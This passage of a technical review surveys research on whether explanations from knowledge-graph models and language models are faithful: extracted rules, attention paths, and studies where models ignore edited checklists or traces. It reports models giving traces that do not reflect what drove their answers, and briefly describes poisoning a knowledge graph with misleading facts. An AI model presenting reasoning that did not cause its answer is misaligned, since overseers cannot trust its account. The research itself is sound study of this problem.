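| Freebase | 57.7% | 53.8% | 53.8% |
| NELL | 72.2% | 71.3% | 65.2% |
| WordNet | 75.3% | 66.6% | 58.1% |
| Family | 90.2% | 90.4% | 93.1% |

The loss of accuracy varies a lot between datasets. MMDRUM lost 17 points on WordNet. On NELL, nearly all of its loss came from one version, where accuracy fell from 87.0% to 59.5%. It stayed within half a point of DRUM on the other three versions. The simplest model did best on the family data, perhaps because single rules such as "the brother of an uncle is an uncle" are enough for that data.

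MMDRUM also cannot learn a rule that needs two separate links between the same pair, such as "x is a citizen of y if x was born in y and lives in y". SMDRUM can, but many of the more complex rules it learned on the family data were irrelevant, and Wang and colleagues suspect overfitting. Under one of these rules, x is y's sister if x is the sister of one of y's sisters and also the sister of someone whose brother is y, though the first condition is almost enough by itself.

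### Graph neural networks with no sound rules

Unlike DRUM, which adds up recognizable paths, a graph neural network gives every entity a list of numbers and updates it in rounds. In each round, the network computes an entity's new numbers from its own old ones and those of its neighbours, with separate weights for each relation. After the last round, it predicts a fact if the corresponding number reaches a threshold. R-GCN, which Schlichtkrull and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a standard design of this kind.

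Unlike DRUM, these networks can have negative weights, so a new fact can cancel a prediction. Suppose a fever adds 2 to Alice's flu score, each vaccinated contact subtracts 0.1, and the network predicts flu if the score is at least 1. The rule "anyone with a fever has flu" matches the network as long as she has no more than ten vaccinated contacts. With an eleventh, the score falls below 1, but the rule still fires, because adding facts never stops a Datalog rule from firing. The rule is therefore unsound, and adding conditions to it doesn't help, since enough extra contacts can always outweigh them.

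Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, found this kind of negative influence in every R-GCN they trained in the standard way, for every relation the network could predict. This proves that none of these networks had any sound Datalog rules.

For one dataset, Morris and colleagues added many facts to WordNet by applying simple rules of the form "if R(x, y), then S(x, y)", which should have made those rules easy to learn. An R-GCN trained on this data reached 99.66% accuracy, but none of the rules used to generate the data were sound for the model. They then trained the same design with all negative weights set to zero. Its accuracy was 99.67%, and 98% of the generating rules were sound for it.

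The ordinary R-GCN may still have learned something resembling the rules. Soundness requires a rule to hold on every possible dataset, and the dataset that refutes it may contain an unrealistic number of extra facts, such as eleven thousand vaccinated contacts instead of a plausible eleven. A network could therefore follow a rule on all realistic data and still fail the definition. Morris and colleagues list more relaxed definitions as future work. But a developer who wants to show such a rule to users has no guarantee of when it will stop holding, even if the network is highly accurate on a test set. The proof also covers only networks that add up the numbers from neighbouring nodes, while some versions of R-GCN divide by the number of neighbours.

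### Networks without negative weights

If a network has no negative weights, it is monotonic, meaning that adding a fact can never cancel a prediction. An investigator can then easily check a rule by running the network on the smallest datasets that satisfy the rule's body. If the network predicts the rule's conclusion every time, it will also do so on any dataset that contains one of these, so the rule is sound.

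Monotonic networks cannot learn exceptions. When Morris and colleagues generated part of the data with rules such as "if R(x, y), then T(x, y), unless y has a link of type S", the ordinary R-GCN had 89.0% accuracy and the monotonic version 66.9%. They also tried compromises that removed only the smaller weights. As they removed more, accuracy fell from 79.5% to 71.1% and then 69.6%, while the share of the exception-free generating rules that were sound rose from 0% to 8% and then 30%. That share was 52% for the fully monotonic network.

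Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau (2025), in *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions*, extended the approach to the more common design, in which a network predicts a link by comparing the two entities' lists of numbers. With one popular comparison method, the restriction lowered accuracy from 92.7% to 88.6% on a WordNet dataset with added rules but raised it from 58.8% to 91.0% on a Freebase benchmark. Part of that gain probably reflects a badly set threshold in the unrestricted network, which found 96.5% of the true facts but got almost half of its positive predictions wrong.

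They also proved that certain monotonic networks each have a finite Datalog program that is both sound and complete. A computer could in principle find this program by checking every rule of a certain form, but in their experiments they searched only for rules with one or two conditions. The rules they extracted were therefore sound, but not shown to be complete.

The same proof shows how a sound rule can still mislead. Suppose the rule "x is the uncle of y if x is the brother of z and z is the parent of y" is sound for one of these networks. The network summarizes x and y separately, so it cannot check whether x's sibling and y's parent are the same person. A looser rule must therefore also be sound, such as "x is the uncle of y if x is anybody's brother and y has a parent". A trace that names the shared relative would cite a sound rule, but the network would make the same prediction if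 x and y were unrelated.

The number of sound rules isn't a sign of quality either, because almost any rule is sound for a network that predicts that almost every possible fact is true. On a NELL benchmark, 970 of the 980 possible one-condition rules were sound for one monotonic network. The network found all the true facts in the test, but 48% of its positive predictions were wrong.

### When the network averages its neighbours

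Many graph neural networks average the numbers from a node's neighbours instead of adding them up, so a new neighbour can cancel a prediction even without negative weights. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (Morris and Horrocks, 2025) describes a network that gives an entity a property if at least half of its neighbours have it. Adding a neighbour without the property can bring the share below half. No program in first-order logic, a much richer language than Datalog, can express this condition for graphs of every size, so no set of such rules is both sound and complete for this network.

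Morris and Horrocks instead construct a sound rule for each prediction by fully describing the entity's surroundings, including how many neighbours it has. On a dataset about universities, these rules had 25 conditions on average. When the procedure first searched for a simpler sound rule that gave the same prediction, the average fell to 11.

Some of the simpler rules were absurd. One network on the university data had the sound rule that everything is a publication, with no conditions. Morris and Horrocks trace this to publications having no incoming links in the dataset. Networks of this type averaged 91.5% accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy could easily have missed the problem. The rule is a useful explanation because it correctly describes what the network does, even though it is false about universities.

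Networks with perfect test scores can differ in which rules are sound for them. On WordNet data with added symmetric facts, where R(x, y) always comes with R(y, x), two types of network without negative weights reached 100% accuracy. For the networks that summed the values from neighbouring nodes, all the rules used to generate the added facts were sound. The networks that averaged those values had, on average, fewer than one sound rule each among the simple kinds that Morris and Horrocks checked. The two types of network gave the same answers on the test data but would give different answers on other inputs.

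### The same answers by a different route

A sound and complete rule set can't diverge from the model in that way, because it gives the same answers as the model on every possible dataset. It therefore correctly predicts what the model will do if someone adds or removes any fact. If the lender's whole system had such a rule set, and the postcode were among the recorded facts, the rules would have to use the postcode. Otherwise they would give the same answer on both sides of the river, while the system gives different ones.

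But a program can give the same answers as the model without computing them the same way. Suppose Alice has met five flu patients. The flu model adds 1 for each patient and compares the total, 5, with 1.5. The faithful program looks for two different patients, and any of ten pairs will do. If its trace lists Bob and Carol, that choice is arbitrary, since the model used all five contacts equally. Removing Bob from the data would leave the prediction unchanged.

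A sound and complete rule set can even include a fact that has no effect on the model's output. Suppose a model predicts flu for everyone with a fever and ignores all other facts. The single rule "fever, therefore flu" is sound and complete. Adding the rule "fever and a contact with flu, therefore flu" keeps the set sound and complete, because the new rule derives nothing extra. A trace could then use the second rule and list Alice's contact with Bob as part of the reason. This explanation fails under the causal definition that Barez and colleagues use, since the contact had no effect.

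The problem also occurs with DRUM, because its complete extraction algorithm keeps every combination of paths that scores above the threshold, even when some of the paths are superfluous. An investigator can screen out these combinations by removing each cited fact in turn and checking whether the remaining facts still lead to the prediction. For Alice's five contacts, this would show that any two are enough.

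How much the model's reasoning process matters depends on who is asking. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness in terms of that process, so equivalence isn't enough by their definition. A patient who wants to know which facts would have changed her diagnosis can get a correct answer from an equivalent rule set. The same rule set may not show an engineer how to repair the model, because deleting a bad rule doesn't change the model's weights, and the equivalence doesn't show which weights to change.

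A developer can avoid the question of faithfulness by discarding the model and running the extracted rules in its place, so that the rules produce the answers. For MMDRUM this changes no predictions, but for other systems it can lower accuracy considerably. In *GLIDR*, Johnson, Kerce and Fekri (2025) tested their rule learner, which can handle rules with branches and loops, both as a weighted model and as extracted rules. On the family data, the weighted model ranked the right answer first 93.2% of the time, and the extracted rules did so 68.4% of the time. On two other datasets the figures fell from 73.5% to 61.7% and from 87.8% to 71.2%. The scores they list for rival systems, including Neural-LP and DRUM, all come from the weighted models, so they don't show how well those systems' extracted rules would perform alone.

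## Knowledge-graph paths offered as explanations

Many systems built on knowledge graphs offer a path of linked facts for each answer, whereas an extracted rule set has to account for everything a model predicts. *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (Raman, Chan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of James, who decides not to print his cards because he wants to be more personal. The question is what type of cards he chooses instead. A path supporting the answer "handwritten" links it to "print" as an antonym. The path is readable and plausible, but the model also had the text of the question and could have reached "handwritten" from that alone.

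### How attention picks the path

Question-answering systems of this kind score each possible answer separately. A language model turns the question and the answer into a list of numbers, t. A graph network turns the facts about the concepts they mention into a second list, g, and a classifier combines the two:

score(q, a) = c(t, g).

The system gives the answer with the highest score. In path-based models, g is a weighted sum over the paths between the concepts,

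g = Σ_p α_p · v_p,

where v_p is the list of numbers for path p and α_p is its attention weight, which the network computes afresh for each question. The path with the largest weight becomes the explanation.

Recommendation systems have a similar structure. They build one list of numbers for the user and one for the item, such as a film, and multiply the lists together to estimate how much the user will like the item. They use facts from the graph to build those lists, again with attention weights, and present the facts with the largest weights as the explanation.

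An attention weight measures a path only relative to other paths. Suppose the classifier adds a score from the text to a score from the graph. The text gives "handwritten" 5 points and its nearest rival 3, while the graph gives them 0.5 and 0.4. One path may hold 90% of the attention, but the classifier would still choose "handwritten" without the graph. The text bypasses the graph, and the attention weights don't measure how much the text contributed.

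Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Is Not the Only Choice*, raise two other objections. They trained the same recommendation model three times and found that the attention weights on 16 paths differed from run to run. The weights also favoured common, uninformative paths, such as those through the category "Musical Instrument" in a data set of musical instruments. The first objection is weaker than it looks, because three separately trained models may really depend on different paths. Their alternative is more useful. They search for the smallest change γ to a path's numbers that lowers the recommendation score s by a set amount β, by minimizing

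size of γ + λ · max(0, β − (s − s_γ)),

where s_γ is the score after the change. The resulting fall in the score becomes the path's weight. This measures an effect on the output, which attention does not.

### Corrupting every link in the graph

Raman and colleagues tested whether such models need meaningful paths. They trained each model on the true graph, froze it, and then altered every link in the graph. Of their four simple methods, one swapped the relations of random pairs of links, one replaced each relation with the least plausible one, one connected links to the wrong concepts, and one deleted all but ten links. They also trained a policy, a program that learns by trial and error, to choose which relations to replace. They limited it to implausible replacements and rewarded it when the model still answered well.

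The table shows the accuracy of MHGRN, one of their two question-answering models, on science questions (OpenBookQA) and everyday questions (CommonsenseQA).

| Graph at the time of answering | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| True graph | 68.0% | 57.2% |
| Relations swapped | 67.3% | 53.4% |
| Relations replaced by implausible ones | 67.6% | 52.2% |
| Links rewired | 67.0% | 52.2% |
| All but ten links deleted | 67.6% | 51.0% |
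| Learned corruption | 67.7% | 55.5% |
| Graph's numbers set to zero | 66.4% | 54.0% |
| Separate model trained without a graph | 62.0% | 53.4% |

On OpenBookQA, no corruption lowered the score by more than one point, although the true graph seemed to add six points in the comparison with the separate model. A path from the nearly empty graph could hardly have explained many answers. But that comparison exaggerates how much MHGRN used the graph. MHGRN still scored 66.4% with the graph's numbers set to zero, so only about 1.6 of the six points depended on graph facts when it answered. The rest probably came from some effect that training with the graph had on the part that reads the text. The corrupted graphs did little harm on this test mainly because the model hardly used the true one.

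On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, the model did use the graph when it answered. All four simple corruptions erased the gain from the graph, and deletion left MHGRN performing worse than the model trained without a graph.

The recommendation systems depended more on the graph's links than on the names of the relations. On film ratings, RippleNet ranked a film the user had watched above another film 97.5% of the time, compared with 91.3% for a model without a graph. Swapping every relation name did not change RippleNet's figure, but rewiring the links lowered it to 93.4%, and deleting links lowered it to 90.2%. A second system, KGCN, fell from 96.6% to 90.4% after deletion but lost less than half a point after rewiring. If RippleNet displays a path through a shared director for a recommended film, the link may therefore have affected the recommendation, but the label "director" probably did not.

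### A signal that people cannot read

The learned corruption kept more than half of the graph's benefit on CommonsenseQA, even though the relations were chosen to make little sense. Raman and colleagues fairly conclude that the models do not use the graph as a person would. This does not show that the models ignored the corrupted graph. The policy was rewarded for preserving accuracy, so training favored keeping whatever signal the model relied on. The policy also left every link in place and changed only the links' names. The experiment is therefore evidence against the readable path as the cause of the answer, but something else in the graph may have been the cause.

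Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GNN is a Counter?*, provide a candidate for that signal. They built a model that assigns each type of link a number between 0 and 1 and adds up the numbers across the graph. A link's type consists of its relation and whether each end is a concept from the question or from the answer. The model has no information about which concepts a link connects, so it cannot distinguish "classroom" from "kitchen". It still scored 74.5% on CommonsenseQA, against 71.1% for MHGRN and 68.7% for the text model alone. (These scores are higher than those in the table because the text model was larger.) Its graph component has about 3,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 547,000 in MHGRN's. When they retrained MHGRN and two similar systems with a method that removes unneeded parts, they could remove the information about individual concepts without losing accuracy.

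Counting would explain much of what Raman and colleagues saw. Random swaps scramble the counts around a question, which fits the losses on CommonsenseQA, while a policy rewarded for accuracy could choose new names that keep the total high. But counting is only a possible explanation, because a counter that matches MHGRN's accuracy may work differently. If MHGRN does count, a faithful explanation would be a tally of links, and a single chain would misdescribe the method.

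Raman and colleagues also asked three people to judge whether the paths made sense and whether they were relevant to the question and answer. From each data set, the study used 30 questions that MHGRN had answered correctly, and took the path with the most attention for each answer option. On a scale from 0 to 1, paths from the true graph scored about 0.36 for making sense on both data sets, and 0.08 and 0.11 for relevance. Paths from the graph with the learned corruption scored 0.35 and 0.20 for making sense, and again near 0.1 for relevance.

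These ratings are weak evidence. Agreement between the raters was 0.19, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Each question also had four or five options, so most of the paths led to wrong answers and would be expected to look irrelevant. The ratings suggest that the paths were often unconvincing, but a nonsensical path can still have driven the model's output.

### Language models that answer from paths

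In newer systems, a large language model receives the graph's facts as text. *Evaluating Knowledge Graph Based Retrieval Augmented Generation Methods under Knowledge Incompleteness*, a 2025 comparison, describes two well-known designs. In RoG, the language model first writes a plan consisting of a sequence of relations. A program then looks up the paths in the graph that fit the plan, and the model answers from them. In Think-on-Graph, the language model explores the graph step by step, keeping the most promising paths.

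Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *PathMind*, write the general scheme as

P(a | q, G) = Σ_π P(a | q, π) · P(π | q, G),

where q is the question, G the graph, π a path and a the answer. The second factor is the selection step, in which a network chooses paths. The first is the chance that the language model gives answer a when it has both the question and the path. If the path were the only route to the answer, this factor would be P(a | π). Because q is still there, the model can answer from the question and its own memory, which is a bypass.

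The choice of path can also depend on the answer. *PathMind* trains its selector to give high scores to correct answers and low scores to everything else nearby. The selector therefore partly predicts answers, and it may return a path because that path leads to an answer it already scored highly.

Constrained decoding is a stricter method. A language model writes one small piece of text at a time, and the program blocks every piece that would take the path outside the graph, so every link in the finished path exists in the graph. *The Path Matters* (Hernandez, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets the model only choose among the links that leave its current position, or stop. The answer is the place where it stops, so no other text can contradict the path. Ranking the models by answer accuracy sometimes gave a different order from ranking them by agreement with the expected path,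 so some models must have reached right answers by unexpected routes. Even in this design, the path doesn't show why the model chose each link.

A path can exist in the graph without having influenced the answer. Liu and colleagues give the example of asking which company competes with Amazon. One path connects Amazon to Walmart because both invest in retail, and another connects them because both are partners of Google. Both paths exist in the graph and end at Walmart, but only the first supports the answer. A language model that learned in training that Walmart is a competitor could cite either path.

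It is easy to find a path to an answer that is already known. To prepare training examples, *Follow the Path* (2025) took each question's known answer and extracted all the shortest paths that led to it, often more than one. This is a reasonable way to make examples, but a system that already has its answer could produce explanations the same way, and every link in them would pass a check against the graph.

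Some systems use paths that don't come from a graph. In *KnowPath*, by Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), the language model first writes a path from memory, uses it to guide a search of the graph, and falls back on it if the search fails. On a set of complex questions, the language model alone scored 39.2% and the full system scored 73.5%. Without the graph search, when the model worked only from paths it had written itself, the system scored 64.7%, which kept about three quarters of the improvement. A user who sees such a path needs to know whether it came from the graph or from the model.

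### Removing or replacing the path

*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 125 questions. Each prompt contained up to 50 facts from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, including the chain of facts needed for the answer. The score is F1, which here measures word overlap between an answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1.

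When the prompt told the models to use only the supplied facts, they scored 0.579 with the right facts, 0.005 when Canedo substituted facts from another question, and 0.035 with no facts. This is good evidence that the facts mattered, but the models would show the same pattern if they could already recall the answers and gave them only when the supplied facts confirmed them.

A second prompt also allowed the models to use their own knowledge. They scored 0.627 with the right facts and 0.231 with another question's facts. Nearly all of the 0.231 came from memory, since with the wrong facts the models scored 0.551 on questions they could already answer without a graph and 0.006 on the rest. A path in the prompt is therefore often unnecessary when the model already knows the answer. A model would have no such memory of a company's private graph, so the path would matter much more there.

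It is less clear whether irrelevant facts suppress what a model knows. The models scored 0.299 without any facts, slightly more than with irrelevant ones, but Canedo used a different prompt for that test, which could explain the difference. GPT-5 scored higher with irrelevant facts (0.387) than without any (0.334), while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.027 with irrelevant facts.

Canedo also found that, on average, 85% of the facts models cited as evidence matched a fact in the prompt. Canedo calls this measure faithfulness, but it shows only that the cited facts were available to the models. Asking the models to cite their evidence before answering raised the percentage by about three points but lowered the answer score by about two.

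*Why Neighborhoods Matter* (Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz, 2026) studied agents that explore a graph and then submit an answer with the entities that support it. The agents visited ten to twelve entities per question and cited about two. To reduce the role of memory, Terrenzi and colleagues removed the questions that the language model could answer unaided, which left 25. They then changed the graph and ran each agent again. The table shows how many questions each of three versions of the agent answered correctly. The "evidence first" agent had to submit valid citations before its answer, and the "visited only" agent could cite only entities it had visited.

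| Graph in the second run | Standard agent | Evidence first | Visited only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (first run) | 19 | 20 | 18 |
| Cited entities removed | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| Random entities removed | 21 | 19 | 20 |
| Only cited entities kept | 17 | 7 | 6 |
| Visited but uncited entities removed | 17 | 17 | 15 |

The cited entities clearly mattered, because removing them did far more damage than removing others at random. But they were not enough for the two agents with citation rules, which answered only six or seven questions when only those entities were left. The rules were meant to prevent agents from inventing citations afterwards, and they did not make the citations more complete.

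The last row is less reliable. Even random removal changed about a third of the answers, so a loss of two or three questions may be partly chance. A second run also tests whether an agent can find the answer in the altered graph, which is not quite the same as whether the first run used the missing entities.

The links in a path may not matter equally. *MissDiag* (2026) compares several kinds of system on incomplete graphs and finds that losing facts next to the answer does the most consistent harm. Losing facts near the start of the path sometimes makes no difference or even helps. A three-link path may therefore look like a chain of reasoning when the system only looked up the last link. *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the usual tests often include questions that a single fact in the graph already answers, so a high score does not show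 that a model reasoned along a path.

*Learning Efficient and Generalizable Graph Retriever for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2025) reports a more favourable figure. GPT-4o-mini judged that at least 90% of the successful answers rested on the retrieved facts. But a judge of this kind can only compare the answer with the facts, so it cannot determine whether the answering model would have given the same answer without them.

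### When the path contradicts the model's memory

A contradiction separates the path from the model's memory better than a removal does, because the two then lead to different answers. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) use this example in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*: "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" To answer "Italy", a model has to accept the new link from Paris to Italy and still remember that the tower is in Paris.

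The main test used yes-or-no questions about causes, where guessing would score 50%. When the supplied link agreed with common knowledge, GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored between 90% and 100%. When it added something new, such as that heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, accuracy was between 60% and 75%. When it contradicted common knowledge, accuracy fell to nearly 50%, because the models sometimes followed the link and sometimes what they had learned in training. A reader of the trace could not have predicted which would determine the answer. Newer models may do better.

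Researchers have measured the same conflict more often with ordinary text than with graph paths, and the results vary widely. Canedo reports that Wu and colleagues found models abandoned their own knowledge for retrieved text about 60% of the time, while Xie and colleagues found models kept to memory in more than 80% of cases about popular subjects. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) tests Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on questions it could answer unaided. The model still answered 84% correctly when the prompt included irrelevant text, but only 20% to 32%, depending on the test, when the text was wrong. Extra training to trust its memory when appropriate raised accuracy with wrong text to between 66% and 90%.

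An unrelated passage, like the swapped facts in Canedo's experiment, is a much milder test than a false one. Canedo cites an attack on knowledge graphs in which Zhao and colleagues inserted misleading facts, cutting RoG's F1 score from 70% to 38%. The drop shows that the facts RoG retrieves affect its answers, and that a path can be the true cause of a wrong answer.

Developers have begun to build the conflict into their systems. *KG-TRACES* (2025) instructs the language model to label which statements are facts and which are knowledge it has inferred. These labels would be useful to a reader, but the model writes them itself, so they need the same testing as the path. *When to Trust* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that graph-based systems are often badly overconfident. Its method uses two prompts that tell the model to suppose its answer was wrong and to answer again. One prompt blames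 a poor path, and the other blames the model's use of the path. The method places more confidence in an answer that stays the same under both prompts. But the path does not change, so a different answer may show only that the model responded to the suggestion that it was wrong.

*TruthfulRAG* (2025) compares the path with the model's memory more directly. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to select paths that conflict with the model's incorrect memory. Such a path is more likely to have caused an answer than one that agrees with the model's memory. To confirm that a path caused a particular answer, an investigator can change the last fact in the path, for instance from "Walmart" to another company, and check whether the answer changes.

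## Language models whose checklists, queries and execution traces were edited

When an investigator edits a path in a knowledge graph, it is often unclear what answer a faithful system should give. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues avoided this problem in *Breaking the Chain* by choosing tasks in which a fixed function determines which answer follows from the trace. A language model fills in a structured trace, such as a checklist, and then states an answer. If someone edits the checklist, the function gives the one answer that agrees with the new version.

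Developers call this schema-guided reasoning, and its main attraction is control. For example, a teacher who disagrees with one tick on a marking rubric expects the grade to change when they change the tick. The experiments covered four datasets.

| Dataset | Task | What the model writes first | What the function does |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | Grade a chemistry answer | A rubric with 6 to 8 items | Counts the items marked true |
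| AVeriTeC | Check a factual claim | Yes-or-no answers to 1 to 7 sub-questions | Turns them into a verdict |
| TabFact | Check a statement against a table | A query | Runs the query |
| CRUXEval | Predict what a short Python function returns | The variables' values, line by line | Works out the result from those values |

### The diagram and the two edits

The causal diagram has three parts: the input x, the structure m and the answer y. The input is meant to affect the answer only through the structure, so that y = C(m), where C is the fixed function. But the model still has x in its prompt when it writes y, so x can also affect y directly.

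Somov and colleagues relate their diagram to the front-door criterion, Judea Pearl's method for estimating an effect, which assumes that the effect passes entirely through a mediator. Their experiment doesn't need that assumption, because they set the mediator themselves and keep the input fixed.

They replaced the model's structure with the correct one if it was wrong, and corrupted it to imply a different answer if it was right. They then placed the edited structure, m\*, at the start of the model's reply and had the model complete the reply with a new answer, y\*.

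In one example, a student explains why removing the fifth electron from a silicon atom takes far more energy than removing the third or fourth. The rubric has eight items worth one point each. Qwen-3 8B, an open model from Alibaba, correctly marked seven of them true and gave a grade of 7. The researchers then marked one of the seven false, and the model lowered the grade to 6, as it should.

With a second student, the same model marked four items true, which is worth 4 points, but gave a grade of 6. Only two items should have been true, and when the researchers supplied the correct rubric, the model gave a grade of 2. *Breaking the Chain* presents this as a successful correction, but only the second grade followed from its rubric.

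### Agreement before and after the edit

The main measures are

agreement before = share of cases where y = C(m),

strict agreement = share of cases where y = C(m) and y\* = C(m\*),

and the gap between them. The first student counts towards both measures and the second towards neither. Suppose that for a third student the model ticks five items, grades the answer 5, and keeps the 5 after the researchers remove a tick. That case counts only towards agreement before. Over the three students, agreement before is 67%, strict agreement is 33%, and the gap is 33 points.

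The study tested twelve open models from the Qwen, Llama, Falcon and Gemma families, with 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Their average results were as follows.

| Dataset | Agreement before | Agreement after | Strict agreement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 63% | 58% | 46% | 18 points |
| AVeriTeC | 70% | 55% | 46% | 24 points |
| TabFact | 29% | 48% | 22% | 7 points |
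| CRUXEval | 46% | 30% | 23% | 24 points |

Somov and colleagues conclude that models treat these structures as influential context but don't reliably base the answer on them. The gap between agreement before the edit and strict agreement is weak evidence for this on its own, because a model has to succeed both before and after the edit to pass the strict test. Suppose a model always uses the rubric but miscounts at random, and gets the count right with probability p. Its agreement before the edit is p and its strict agreement is p², so the gap is p(1 − p), which can reach 25 percentage points even though the model never bypasses the rubric.

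Random slips could explain most of the gap on the rubrics. Qwen-3 32B agreed with its own rubric 85% of the time and with the edited one 86% of the time, yet it still has a gap of 10 points. The column for agreement after the edit is therefore more informative than the gap, and it shows clear losses only for fact-checking and code.

TabFact's small gap is misleading in the opposite way, because models rarely agreed with their own queries and agreement had little room to fall. Of the cases where the model agreed with its query before the edit, about a quarter failed the strict test, about the same share as for the rubrics. Agreement rose after the edit, perhaps because the edited queries were better formed than many the models had written.

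On most datasets, models followed corrupting edits more often than correcting ones, which would be a problem for a teacher who wants to repair rubrics. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because a model received a correction only when its structure was wrong, and that probably happened on harder questions.

### Why the largest Qwen model did worst on code

The largest Qwen model's agreement on code traces fell from 74% before the edit to 17% after it, and its strict agreement was 16%. Random errors cannot explain a gap of 58 points. Across the six Qwen models, agreement before the edit rose from 26% for the smallest to 74% for the largest, while agreement after the edit stayed between 17% and 35%.

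Somov and colleagues suggest that a model that is good at code can work out the result directly from the function and its input. Its answer agrees with the original trace because both are right, but it gives the same answer after the trace is edited, so the two no longer agree. High agreement before an edit may therefore show only that a model is good at the task.

This explanation is plausible, but the study did not measure how well the models predict results without writing a trace. Ability also can't be the full explanation, because Llama-3.1 70B agreed with its traces 60% of the time before the edit and 47% after it.

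The code edits also make the trace conflict with the code. In one example, a function computes y = 4 from the input 3 and returns y × 2. The researchers changed the 4 in the trace to 7, so a faithful model should answer 14. But the trace doesn't include the instruction to double y, so the model has to consult the code, which shows that y should be 4. A careful programmer might well assume the 7 was a mistake and answer 8. That would be sensible if the goal were a correct answer, but for a user trying to control the output by editing the trace, the edit would still have no effect.

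Fact-checking provides more direct evidence that models can bypass the structure. Models reached the right verdict 82% of the time without a checklist but only 59% with one, so they clearly had another way to reach it. In rubric grading, accuracy was about 27% with or without the rubric, so the input seems to offer no easy shortcut. The four largest models had gaps of only 6 to 15 points on that task.

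### Handing the last step to a tool

Somov and colleagues had eight of the models pass the structure to a tool to find out how much of the gap came from difficulty in computing C. After filling in a rubric, the model writes a call containing a list such as [True, False, True], and ordinary code counts the true items. The tool's result replaces the model's answer. For queries, the model copies the query and the tool runs it.

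Most gaps then fell below 3 points. The main exceptions were two small models on the rubrics, Gemma-2 2B (a 26-point gap) and Falcon-3 3B (18 points), which had trouble writing a correct call. The reported comparison leaves out code traces, which had shown the largest gaps.

It is hard to say how much the tool helped, because the paper gives two different sets of gaps without it. For fact-checking, the tool comparison starts from gaps of 63 points for Qwen-3 8B and 62 for Qwen-3 1.7B, while the main results give 41 and 17. Both sets are supposed to measure agreement before the edit minus strict agreement when the model works out the verdict itself, and the paper doesn't explain why they differ. With the tool, neither gap exceeds 3 points, so the tool reduced the smaller model's gap by at least 14 points and perhaps by as much as 60.

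The tool also narrows the experiment to testing whether the model passes on the right list, because code always counts the ticks correctly. A gap near zero shows that the model passed on the edited list as reliably as its own. This is useful for a teacher because the grade will now reflect their changes to the rubric.

It doesn't show why the model ticked those items. A model that ticks fewer items for students who write clumsy English could still copy every edited rubric perfectly. Its trace would omit the influence of the English, just as the lender's trace omits the postcode.

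### Difficulty or bypass

Somov and colleagues conclude from the tool results that most of the apparent unfaithfulness comes from the difficulty of computing C, and that models seldom truly bypass the structure. But the researchers count only the tool's result, so a model that would have judged a claim from the evidence can't substitute its own verdict. The tool would therefore close the gap whether models had trouble computing C or bypassed the structure.

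Difficulty alone also does not easily explain why agreement falls after an edit, since counting six ticks is no harder than counting seven. If a model's answers match its own structure more often than an edited one, some of the earlier agreement probably came from something other than working the answer out from the structure.

The accuracy figures for the table queries suggest that many of the models' correct verdicts came from the table itself and had little to do with the query in the trace. Models were right 49% of the time when they gave their own verdict after writing a query, but only 28% of the time when the tool supplied the verdict. Some of the loss may come from badly formatted tool calls, but if the models had been working out the query results themselves, exact execution should have improved their accuracy. Using the tool's verdict also lowered accuracy in fact-checking, from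 59% to 50%, but not with the rubrics.

Neither explanation fits all four datasets. Counting errors may account for most of the gap in rubric grading, while bypass better explains the large Qwen models' results on code. In fact-checking, the fixed instructions tell the model to base its verdict on the checklist but do not state the rule for doing so. The model has to infer the rule from worked examples in the prompt, so it may also sometimes disagree with the function because it has inferred a different one.

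### Telling the model to follow the structure

A model might also ignore an edited checklist because it conflicts with the evidence and the model hasn't been told which to trust. Somov and colleagues tried a prompt in which they warned the model of possible edits and told it to prioritize the structure. In a stronger version, they told it to treat the structure as the ultimate truth, even against common sense.

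They report small effects. Averaged over eight models, strict agreement under the stronger prompt rose from 34% to 36% on the rubrics and from 27% to 32% in fact-checking, and fell from 14% to 13% on table queries. They take this as further evidence that the main problem is computing C.

In their results for individual models, however, some of the larger ones improved with the stronger prompt. In fact-checking, strict agreement rose from 46% to 65% for Qwen-3 14B, from 50% to 76% for Qwen-3 32B and from 59% to 75% for Llama-3.1 70B. On the rubrics, it rose from 70% to 86% for the largest Qwen. A firmer instruction doesn't make the ticks easier to count, so these models could already follow the structure more often than they did. On code traces, the largest Qwen stayed at about 15% under every prompt.

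The largest Qwen's fact-checking accuracy fell from 40% under the ordinary prompt to 0% under the strongest, probably because of a technical failure. There are only two possible verdicts, so a model that was merely ignoring the checklist should have been right some of the time. The scoring program may have been unable to read the format of the model's replies. If so, the model's low agreement on this dataset is weak evidence about faithfulness.

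### Training models to follow edits

Somov and colleagues also used direct preference optimization to train two models to follow edited structures. This method uses pairs of responses and makes the model more likely to produce the preferred one. Strict agreement changed as follows.

| Dataset | Qwen-3 8B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 52% → 73% | 27% → 29% |
| AVeriTeC | 31% → 29% | 26% → 29% |
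| TabFact | 19% → 26% | 17% → 18% |
| CRUXEval | 30% → 37% | 22% → 34% |

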